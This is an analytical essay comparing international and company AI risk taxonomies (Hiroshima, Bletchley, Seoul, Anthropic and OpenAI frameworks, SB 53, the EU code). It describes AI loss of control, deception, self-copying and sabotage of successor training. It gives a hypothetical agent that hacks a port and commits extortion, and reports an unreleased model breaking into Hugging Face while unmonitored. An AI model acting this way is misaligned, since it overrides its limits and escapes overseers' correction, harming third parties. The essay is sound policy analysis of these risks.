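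### Privacy twice, copyright not at all

The list's categories overlap. Privacy appears under societal risks and again under threats to democracy and human rights. If a model reveals a journalist's home address, one team may file the case under data protection and another under human rights, or each may leave it to the other. An attack on a power station could fall under offensive cyber capabilities, under health and safety because it interferes with critical infrastructure, or under chain reactions if the blackout spreads. The improvements Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose for the code include a common vocabulary.

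The chain-reaction item overlaps with the other six risks because it describes how far a harm spreads, and any of them could spread. As a separate category, it gives testers nothing specific to look for. It would work better as a question that testers ask about each of the other risks, such as what would happen if every bank in a country relied on the same biased credit model.

The Hiroshima code cites no study, incident or estimate of likelihood for any of its seven items. The OECD report behind it recorded what governments worried about in the first half of 2023, and the OECD called the results "a snapshot in time". The governments' rankings show what they think is important, but don't measure, for example, how often AI-written disinformation changes anyone's vote. The White House text cites no evidence for its five items either, and describes the testing of models as "an open area of scientific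 inquiry".

The G7 had a reasonable case for listing risks before it had evidence of them, because the list was meant to make developers run the tests that would produce that evidence. It would be unwise to wait for proof that a model helps with a biological weapon before listing that risk. The G7 also called the code a "living document" that it would revise. But it set no criteria for adding or removing items, so even good evidence that a risk was small would not require the G7 to remove it.

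Several harms appear in the code but not in its list of seven risks. Copyright is one of them, although it came second in the questionnaire. Action 11 merely encourages organisations to put "appropriate safeguards" in place for intellectual property and personal data. Action 8 commits organisations to research on protecting children and vulnerable groups, among other subjects, and to work on managing environmental and climate impacts. The code does not address job losses and mentions workers only as people who need training.

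The arrangement makes some sense for copyright and the environment, because testing a finished model reveals little about whether its developer had permission to use a novelist's books or how much electricity the training took. That reason doesn't apply to child safety, since a tester can easily check how a chatbot responds to someone who says she is twelve. Bias, which Action 1 covers, is no easier to test. The G7 returned to child safety in 2026.

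In the preamble, the G7 calls it unacceptable for organisations to build or deploy advanced AI if doing so would weaken democratic values, be "particularly harmful" to people or communities, help terrorists, encourage crime, or seriously endanger safety, security and human rights.

These limits sound like the AI Act's bans but are less precise. A company can find out whether its product scrapes faces from the internet, which the Act prohibits, but it has no way to tell when a product is "particularly" harmful to a community. The preamble also leaves unclear how its limits relate to the seven risks. Under Action 1, developers should test for and reduce the risk that a model makes disinformation easier to produce. They should not deploy the model at all if it undermines democratic values, but the code does not specify how much a model must contribute to disinformation before it undermines those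 values.

### Bletchley's shorter list

The British government called the Bletchley summit to work out next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm.

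The governments treated everyday risks separately from those of frontier AI. AI was already in use in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and the declaration lists many matters that need attention there, including human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight. It also notes the danger of manipulated or deceptive content. The governments called all of these issues "critically important", but their agenda for further work concerns frontier AI.

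The declaration names only three areas of risk from frontier AI. The governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation, which they thought advanced models might amplify. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which goes beyond the Hiroshima code's description of chain reactions that could affect up to an entire city.

The Bletchley list is shorter than the G7's partly because it is less specific. It names biotechnology, which is a field of work, but the declaration never states what might go wrong in that field. The declaration also does not mention weapons, self-replication or critical infrastructure. A company could not design a test from it, but it was not meant for that. The governments were choosing which areas to examine before deciding which risks to list, and one aim on their agenda was to identify "AI safety risks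 of shared concern" and build scientific understanding of them.

The declaration's more lasting contribution is to divide risks by cause, into "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means that a system does what people want. When a model helps a criminal with a toxin at the criminal's request, it does what its user intended, and the risk is misuse. If an engineer tells a model to cut a factory's electricity bill and it turns off the fire alarms, the problem is one of control, since the engineer meant no harm.

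The two causes call for different precautions. A developer can reduce misuse by checking who gets access and by training the model to refuse certain requests. Neither measure helps the engineer, who is an authorised user with an ordinary request. The Hiroshima code says that risks may be "accidental or intentional" but doesn't sort its seven items that way, and some would fit both categories. For example, a model might copy itself because a thief told it to, or without being asked. The International AI Safety Report later similarly separated malicious use from malfunctions.

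Bletchley's division between misuse and loss of control does not cover everything either. An employer who buys a biased CV sorter in good faith isn't misusing it, and few people would call the result a loss of control. The declaration puts such cases among the everyday risks, which it does not sort by cause.

### Why China could agree to it

The declaration doesn't record why any country joined, so an explanation has to start from its wording. Countries gave up little by agreeing, because the text creates no legal duties. GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* (2023) reported a common view that the declaration was nonbinding and light-touch.

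The governments also kept the right to classify risks themselves. The declaration provides for categories of risk "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and its agenda for future work repeats the reference to national circumstances. The participants could therefore agree that disinformation is dangerous without agreeing on what it is. China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, set requirements for models with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", as Habuka and Socol de la Osa quote them. An official enforcing those rules and a Canadian election monitor might both say they were fighting disinformation but disagree about nearly every case.

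The Bletchley declaration mentions human rights and fundamental freedoms, but it does not use the words "democracy" or "rule of law". The Hiroshima code refers directly to threats to democratic values, and the G7 presented it as an achievement of democracies, so China could hardly have joined it. The declaration also leaves out military uses of AI, on which the United States and China would have found it much harder to agree.

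Other passages, on help with building AI capacity, narrowing the digital divide and using AI for development, would have appealed to the poorer countries that took part, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia. China had its own interest in such discussions. On 17 October, two weeks before the summit, it had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which Malgieri and Kamath list among that year's developments.

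The countries agreed on little beyond the list of concerns. On the summit's second day, a smaller group met leaders of AI companies to discuss testing new models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as taking part, but not China. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China joined the ministers' discussions but declined to sign their statement, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa.

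## 2024 to 2026: companies asked to name their own severe risks

Governments wrote the Hiroshima and Bletchley lists themselves, but at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, they left much of the choice of risks to companies. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government published on 21 May. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

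Each company promised to publish a safety framework that explains how it measures severe risks and at what threshold it would consider them intolerable. If precautions could not keep a risk below that threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to a UK government press release.

Under the promise, each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The companies agreed to take advice from outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", but Tech Monitor reported that nobody had agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise even if one abandoned a model that the other would have sold.

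### The two risks the ministers named

A day later, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was more specific. In it, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU recognised two ways a frontier model could pose severe risks. It might give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, including the means of delivering them, or it might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

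Unlike Bletchley's list, this one leaves out cyber-attack and disinformation. Manipulation appears only as a way for a model to escape supervision, so a campaign to mislead voters would not count. The ministers also mentioned workers' skills and energy use, but as matters for innovation policy.

The statement refers to a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, which is useful to testers because the two need different tests. A model may be able to deceive its developer but never do so, or it may try often and fail.

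The ministers planned to work out shared thresholds with companies and researchers, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Companies had to set their own thresholds by the same date, so they had no common standard to follow.

### Two companies and three lists

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Both companies have since revised them, and OpenAI now has two frameworks.

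The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. The second covers models that could replace the few experts who can now design new chemical or biological weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could commit sabotage, for example by tampering with the training of their successors. The fourth covers systems that could automate research, or dramatically speed it up, in fields where fast progress might upset the global balance of power. For now, Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

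OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked. The harm must be plausible, and it must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The relevant capability must be measurable. The harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Risks that don't meet all five criteria can become "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but does not test for in the same way at every major release.

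In May 2026, OpenAI published its other list in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the EU code and a Californian law. The list uses the EU code's four specified risks. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

| Severe risk | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Anthropic's policy, 2026 | OpenAI's own framework, 2025 | OpenAI's legal framework, 2026 |
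|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Two thresholds | Tracked | Listed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | – | – | Research only | Listed, without tiers of their own |
| Cyber-attack | – | – | Tracked | Listed |
| Evading human control | Named | Threshold for sabotage | Research only | Listed |
| AI that speeds up AI research | – | Threshold | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
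| Manipulation of the public | – | – | Removed | Listed as "exploratory" |
| Concentration of power | – | – | – | – |
| Job loss | – | – | – | – |

Chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human control appear in every column. Surprisingly, none of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns cyber-attack. OpenAI has tracked it throughout, and in September 2026 judged that Astra was its first model to reach the higher of its two cyber thresholds, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. A blank in the table means that no threshold in that document obliges the company to respond to the harm, though the company may address it elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, handles some other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

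Even when the companies share a category, they set different thresholds. OpenAI's higher threshold for self-improvement is met if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the overall rate of progress that is plausibly caused by AI and likely to lead to further acceleration.

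To explain the doubling, Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A company progressing three times as fast as before might therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but remain well short of this measure of OpenAI's, although OpenAI would also count a superhuman research agent as crossing its threshold. Anthropic rewrote its definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

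### What the companies added and dropped

In May 2024, ministers meeting in Seoul named the ability of models to copy and adapt themselves as a severe risk. Within a year, Anthropic and OpenAI had both lowered its place in their frameworks. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating the ability as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards and made it a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because it judged that the levels it had first considered didn't warrant those safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI moved self-copying to its research list because it did not think anyone had worked out well enough how this ability could lead to severe harm.

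AI that speeds up AI research took its place. Anthropic added a threshold for it in the same October revision, saying that rapid advances could outpace its ability to spot new dangers. OpenAI gave a similar reason for separating self-improvement from its older "Model Autonomy" category. Neither the Bletchley declaration nor the Seoul ministers had named this risk, although the Hiroshima code's item on models that train other models comes close.

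OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research list. Much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, and building one also requires fissile material and special equipment that a chatbot can't supply. OpenAI argued that nobody could study the risk fully outside a classified setting. Anthropic referred to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it added a threshold in March 2025, but its current thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones.

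The most disputed change was OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its risk categories. OpenAI said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that the risk didn't fit its criteria for severe harm. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the revision as a whole. Some praised the clearer categories and the attention to models that evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns. The commentator thezvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk.

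Thirteen months later, OpenAI brought the subject back in its legal framework because the EU code requires it. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The framework sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other categories and none for manipulation. OpenAI says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and that watching how people use a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

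That is a reasonable view of influence operations, since a persuasive paragraph looks much the same whether a charity or a foreign intelligence service ordered it. But the choice also depends heavily on who makes it. OpenAI's opinion of the risk seems to have changed little between 2025 and 2026, but it restored the category once an outside text required it.

The list may soon change again. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

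### The first question on the Hiroshima form

Companies also describe their risk categories under the Hiroshima code, whose reporting scheme opened in February 2025. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* asks organisations in question 1a how they define or classify different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". The form doesn't define "unreasonable", and organisations answer in free text.

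The form covers only some of the code's seven risks. It has questions about bias, privacy and research on disinformation, and one about research or investment to reduce socio-economic and environmental risks, which are not among the seven. It does not mention weapons, offensive hacking or models that copy themselves, so a developer could answer every question without discussing pathogens.

Question 1a also allows answers that are hard to compare. OpenAI could truthfully reply with the three categories of one framework or the four of the other. A hiring software firm might answer with the AI Act's tiers, and a bank might multiply probability by severity, but neither answer would name kinds of harm as OpenAI's would.

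*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) presents what the OECD called preliminary insights from the submissions of 20 organisations in various countries and industries. A later OECD web page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives the number of reports as 25. Either way, the sample is small and voluntary, so it is better evidence of how participating organisations describe their practices than of how developers in general classify risk.

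The OECD launched version 2.0 of the form on 28 May 2026. Model developers, application developers and deployers now each answer the questions that fit their role, and the form takes account of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The OECD (2026) reports that organisations from seven countries tested it first. The OECD said in its press release that it wanted to reach organisations beyond large model developers, especially smaller firms.

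By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Mistral AI, as well as the retailer Zalando, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Separating the roles should help readers make fair comparisons, since a school has little reason to report on some of the risks that concern OpenAI, such as nuclear weapons. But as membership widens, answers to a general question about risk can reveal less about the few companies whose models might cause a catastrophe.

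### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, by contrast, defines catastrophic risk itself. OpenAI's legal framework restates the law's thresholds as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident to which a model materially contributes. The harm must also come about in one of the ways the law lists. OpenAI includes some of these in its definition of loss of control, including a model that evades its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

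In a hypothetical case, a shipping company asks an AI agent to collect unpaid bills. The agent, without being told to, breaks into the computers of a port that owes money, locks the controls of its cold stores and demands payment. Two engineers die trying to restart the cooling by hand, and $1.2 billion of food and medicine spoils.

Two deaths are far below the law's threshold, but the damage exceeds $1 billion, and meeting either threshold is enough. The agent also committed extortion without a human telling it to, which is one of the ways of causing harm that the law covers. A developer covered by the law would therefore have to treat the risk of such an incident as catastrophic.

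The same incident would not be a severe harm under OpenAI's own framework, which sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident involves two deaths and less than 1% of that damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which would not include the ruin of one port. Both companies acknowledge the difference and address the law's definition in separate documents.

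Small changes to the story would also take it outside the law's definition. If the agent attacked four ports in four different months and spoiled $300 million of goods each time, the total would be the same, but no single incident would reach the limit unless a regulator counted the whole campaign as one. If the port's own software misread a thermometer and ruined the same cargo, the owners of the medicine would be no better off, but nobody would have lost control of a model or suffered extortion.

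A numerical threshold at least lets outsiders check a company's judgement, because a court can count deaths and add up financial losses, whereas it is a matter of opinion whether an event "destabilizes global systems".

### Who should choose

Companies have a good claim to choose their own categories because they usually see a new ability first and can act on it. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026 alone, and governments can't revise a treaty that quickly. Letting companies go first also gave lawmakers results to learn from when they wrote rules later. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

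A company can weaken its commitments just as quickly. In its early policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. That may be right, but the promise made at Seoul had no exception for competition. Anthropic can still say that it keeps that promise, because the Seoul commitments let each company decide what risk is intolerable.

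Anthropic has thresholds for two dangers that arise inside an AI company, sabotage by the company's own AI systems and runaway automation of its own research. Critics also object that companies leave out risks to which they themselves contribute, which is too broad given these thresholds. At the research threshold, Anthropic recommends controls strict enough to stop even a developer's chief executive from bypassing the rules on use. This partly addresses concentration of power, although Anthropic doesn't list it as a risk category.

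The objection is much stronger for harms that would follow if the product worked as intended. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about nerve gas and still sell it to accountants, but preventing the model from replacing accountants would mean giving up much of what the developer hopes to sell. None of the three company lists includes job loss. Concentration of power is missing from both of OpenAI's lists, even though its leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that competition between companies helps prevent such concentration.

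OpenAI's criteria would exclude job loss in any case, because it happens gradually and no test of a model can measure it. Self-interest may have shaped the criteria, since OpenAI wrote them, but it can't be the whole explanation, because groups that sell no models have narrowed their lists too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drafted a framework for developers to adapt. In August 2025, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gave economic security and concentration of power as examples of risks to review. The November version dropped them. Both versions always select the EU code's four risks for full assessment.

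SB 53 has the same gap. If a model put 100,000 people earning $50,000 a year out of work, they would lose $5 billion in wages in the first year, five times the law's $1 billion threshold for damage. The risk still would not qualify as catastrophic under the law, because there would be no single incident, property damage or crime.

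## 2024 to 2026: how the EU code arrived at four specified systemic risks

OpenAI was following the EU code when it put manipulation back on its list of severe risks in 2026. The code requires every signatory of its Safety and Security chapter to assess four specified systemic risks. The independent experts who wrote the chapter started with six risks in November 2024. They worked from a narrow definition in the AI Act and a much broader explanatory note to the same law, and most of the argument about their list is about which of the two should count for more.

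### A narrow definition and a broad recital

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reprints in full, sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on a model and their customers.

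High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. If a small, old model can cause the same harm, the risk isn't specific to these capabilities, however many people are hurt. Requiring this specificity fits awkwardly with the mention of fundamental rights, because few violations of rights require a frontier model.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting thought this threshold would soon cover too many models. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They asked the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

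The broader text is recital 110, one of the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that explain its purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret the law's articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 110* first lists the EU's own examples of systemic risk: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". It then lists the risks that "international approaches" have identified, following the Hiroshima code almost phrase by phrase.

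| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | What recital 110 keeps | What it leaves out or changes |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN risks, including lower barriers to entry for non-state actors | The four kinds of weapon and the lower barriers | Leaves out non-state actors |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Finding flaws, exploiting them and using them in operations | Leaves out the caveat about defensive uses |
| Risks to health and safety from system interaction and tool use | Tool use, control of physical systems, interference with critical infrastructure | Leaves out the heading |
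| Models that copy themselves or train other models | All of it | Nothing |
| Societal risks, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of law | Harmful bias and discrimination | Leaves out breaches of law |
| Threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation and harm to privacy | All of it | Puts disinformation and privacy first, as causes of the threat |
| A chain reaction affecting up to an entire city, domain activity or community | All of it | Nothing |

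The borrowed passage in recital 110 starts with a phrase from a different source, the Bletchley Declaration: "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The recital therefore combines the two lists of autumn 2023 in one sentence without naming either. Its cuts to the borrowed text mostly broaden the risks. For example, without the words about non-state actors, the weapons item plainly covers a government that uses a model to revive an old weapons programme.

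Discrimination appears twice in the recital, once among the EU's own examples and once among the borrowed ones, but it is not one of the code's four specified systemic risks.

### Six risks, then five, then four

The Act calls for a code of practice that identifies the type and nature of systemic risks. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs, and many companies, academics and civil society groups sent them comments. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

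The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists the first draft's six types of risk: cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control, automated use of models for AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Freshfields thought the types seemed to be inspired by sources such as the G7's code. That is true of most of them, but the closest item in the G7's code to automated AI research is the one on models that train other models.

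Participants had two weeks to respond. The feedback form, the AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), asked what should make a risk systemic, which risks the drafters should add, and how they should treat AI-generated sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It allowed 500 characters for each of these answers, compared with 2,000 for answers about copyright.

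Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, objected in its reply, *EU AI Act* (2024), that automated AI research "is not in itself a risk or even a hazard" and could at most make other risks worse. In the second draft, possibly in response, the drafters removed automated research as a separate item. They made it an example under a category renamed "loss of human oversight" and also listed it among the capabilities that can give rise to a risk. They said they had clarified that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves".

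That left five required risks, and discrimination was still one of them. The drafters had narrowed it to "large-scale, illegal discrimination" that results from a model's own tendencies, and excluded deliberate misuse and lawful expression. They put sexual abuse material and intimate images in a separate group of "additional risks for consideration", along with privacy, major accidents, economic stability and the environment. Signatories only had to consider these when looking for further systemic risks.

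The second draft of the code, from December 2024, included discrimination among the risks that signatories "commit to treating" as systemic. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Torchio and Goodger (2025) report that critics attacked this draft for making large-scale discrimination optional, a complaint its text does not support. The drafters removed discrimination from the required list between December 2024 and July 2025, probably in the third draft, in March. Torchio and Goodger report that in the third draft the optional group became risks "for potential consideration", and that critics accused the drafters of putting corporate interests above human rights.

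| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Listed | Required | Required |
| CBRN | Listed | Required, for weapons attacks | Required, for attacks and accidents |
| Loss of control | Listed | Required, as loss of human oversight | Required |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Example under loss of human oversight | Covered in part by loss of control |
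| Manipulation | Listed | Required | Required |
| Discrimination | Listed | Required, if large-scale and illegal | Example that companies must draw on |

In a note in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for companies that sign the code and companies that don't, and suggested that some of the draft's list of systemic risks might belong in the Office's own guidelines. The final code, published on 10 July 2025, kept the list and put it in an appendix.

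### How Appendix 1 works

A company compiles its list of systemic risks partly by conducting its own search, using the first three parts of Appendix 1. It also adds the specified systemic risks, which are named in the fourth part, whatever it finds in its search.

The search starts with the five types of risk in the Act's definition, from public health to society as a whole. The code gives examples under these types that the company must draw on when it compiles its list, including major accidents, public mental health, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, "non-human welfare", economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power, and child sexual abuse material. The company also considers what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel.

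Next the company examines the nature of each candidate. Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the Act's conditions: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. Another six are "contributing" characteristics:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities, or appears only at the frontier;
- it grows with the number of people the model reaches;
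- it can materialise faster than anyone can respond;
- it can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions;
- the damage is hard or impossible to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The code does not specify how many of the six characteristics a risk must have or how to weigh them, so two companies could agree on the facts about a risk and still disagree about whether it is systemic.

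The company also looks at where the risk might come from. Besides the fourteen capabilities, the code lists ten propensities (things a model tends to do) and thirteen "affordances" and other factors, which concern the model's surroundings. Examples of affordances are access to a power station's controls and how easily a user can remove the model's safeguards.

Several items from the Hiroshima code ended up in these supporting lists. Self-copying and control of physical systems are now listed as capabilities. The chain reaction is now a characteristic that companies check for every risk. This works much better than making it a category, as the G7 did, because it overlapped with all the others.

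The specified risks come last. The drafters said they chose them by considering the types, characteristics and sources above, together with international approaches. The definitions are:

- CBRN: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, including by making it significantly easier for malicious people to develop, obtain or use such weapons or materials, or by significantly increasing the impact they could achieve;
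- loss of control: people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", for example because it deceives them, copies itself, seeks power or builds other AI systems on its own;
- cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by automating the discovery of flaws or the scaling of attacks;
- harmful manipulation: enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

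Some of this wording changed after the second draft. That draft's CBRN item covered only attacks with weapons, like the Hiroshima code's. The final version adds accidents, so CBRN could now include a careless laboratory releasing a pathogen after following a model's advice. The second draft also gave election interference as an example of manipulation. The final definition doesn't mention elections, but it includes damage to democracy and fundamental rights. It also refers to exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion, which is the only remaining reference to discrimination among the specified risks.

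### A virus and a hiring tool

Suppose a new model can guide a biology graduate with no laboratory experience through growing a dangerous virus. This is clearly a risk to public health, safety and public security. It is specific to high-impact capabilities if earlier models couldn't give the same help. An outbreak would affect the EU market, and the dangerous advice could reach people through any product built on the model. So the risk has all three essential characteristics.

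The risk that a model helps someone cause a deadly outbreak also has most of the contributing characteristics. The risk grows with the model's capabilities, and a single person could start an outbreak. The outbreak could spread faster than a vaccine programme could respond, overwhelm hospitals and disrupt much else as a result, and cause deaths, which are irreversible. Only the model's reach matters less, because one determined user is enough. The main source of the risk is the model's knowledge of biology, and the risk is greater if its safeguards are easy to remove.

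Now suppose that the same model sits inside the hiring software of 3,000 employers and tends to mark down applicants with foreign surnames. If each employer receives 200 applications a year and one applicant in twenty loses an interview because of the bias, that is 30,000 people a year. This harm falls under the fundamental rights type. Its impact is significant, and it clearly spreads across the value chain, since one flaw reaches every product built on the model. The second draft described this pattern, in which a model passes illegal discrimination on to many downstream systems.

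Bias against job applicants with foreign surnames is hard to describe as "specific" to highly capable models, because much simpler software can also mark these applicants down, and nothing suggests that the problem must get worse as models become more capable. The harm has only some of the contributing characteristics. It depends heavily on reach, since a single biased model can affect a great many people. But it would be slow, and it would be partly reversible because an employer can invite an applicant back once somebody notices.

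Hugging Face had in effect already answered the point about specificity. In its view, high-impact capabilities include being, or seeming, good enough to summarise a person's whole history and decide whether they get unemployment benefit. Nobody would entrust that decision to a weak model. On that reading, discrimination at scale depends on advanced capabilities, because so many organisations hand over the decision on the strength of those capabilities. The argument is good, and the drafters could have accepted it without going beyond the Act's wording.

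They did not explain in their closing statement why they chose otherwise, and mentioned only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". The interpretation of "specific" they urged on the Commission would explain the result, but this is an inference.

Difficulty of measurement can't explain why discrimination is missing from the required list while manipulation is on it. A tester can measure discrimination by sending the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the surname and counting the rejections, which is much easier than finding out whether a chatbot has changed someone's political beliefs. Manipulation isn't obviously more specific to frontier models either, since people ran propaganda campaigns long before these models existed. The case for including it has to be that advanced models make manipulation cheaper, more personal or more effective, a claim that studies of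 persuasion would need to test.

Other law may have made discrimination look less urgent. The AI Act already treats hiring software as high-risk, and a company that discriminates can face claims under equality law. But those duties fall mainly on the employer and the maker of the hiring tool, neither of whom can see how the underlying model learned to rate applicants with certain surnames lower. The model's developer can see this, and the code is the text that addresses model developers.

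Although the difference in treatment is large, the developer must still draw on "non-discrimination" when it compiles its list of risks, and must analyse any such risk it lists. If it concludes that the risk isn't systemic, the code's tests and scenarios don't apply. If it concludes that the risk is systemic, it may use criteria other than measurable tiers if tiers don't suit the risk, whereas it must set tiers for every specified risk.

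That rule also causes a problem for manipulation. OpenAI's legal framework sets no tiers for manipulation, but the code makes no exception for specified risks that are hard to measure. The drafters gave companies the most freedom on risks outside the list, though companies need it less for some of those risks, such as discrimination.

### Too narrow or too speculative

Civil society groups mostly thought the list too narrow. Torchio and Goodger report that critics of the two tiers argued that a hierarchy of systemic risks contradicted both recital 110 and the Act's definition. The argument from the recital is strong, because the recital does not rank its examples. The argument from the definition is weaker, because the definition requires a link to advanced capabilities. Some risks will meet that requirement more easily than others, and a code that made this explicit would not contradict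 the definition.

The final version drops the label "additional risks", but Appendix 1.4 still separates four risks from the rest, and the rule about tiers gives the separation practical consequences. Torchio and Goodger are therefore too generous when they welcome the final version for no longer distinguishing between systemic risks. They also want the AI Office to add discrimination to the appendix at the next review, due by 2027. The appendix already includes it as an example, so only moving it to the specified list would make a difference.

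The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD, 2025) points out that a tool for targeting political messages or making deepfakes can fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules on elections, because it has other uses and an intent to influence votes is hard to prove. The Act's rules for general-purpose models do not explicitly mention elections, so EPD saw the code as an opportunity to strengthen protection and welcomed its references to democratic processes and harmful manipulation. Making harmful manipulation a specified risk helps with the problem of intent, because developers must consider what their models enable, whatever the stated purpose.

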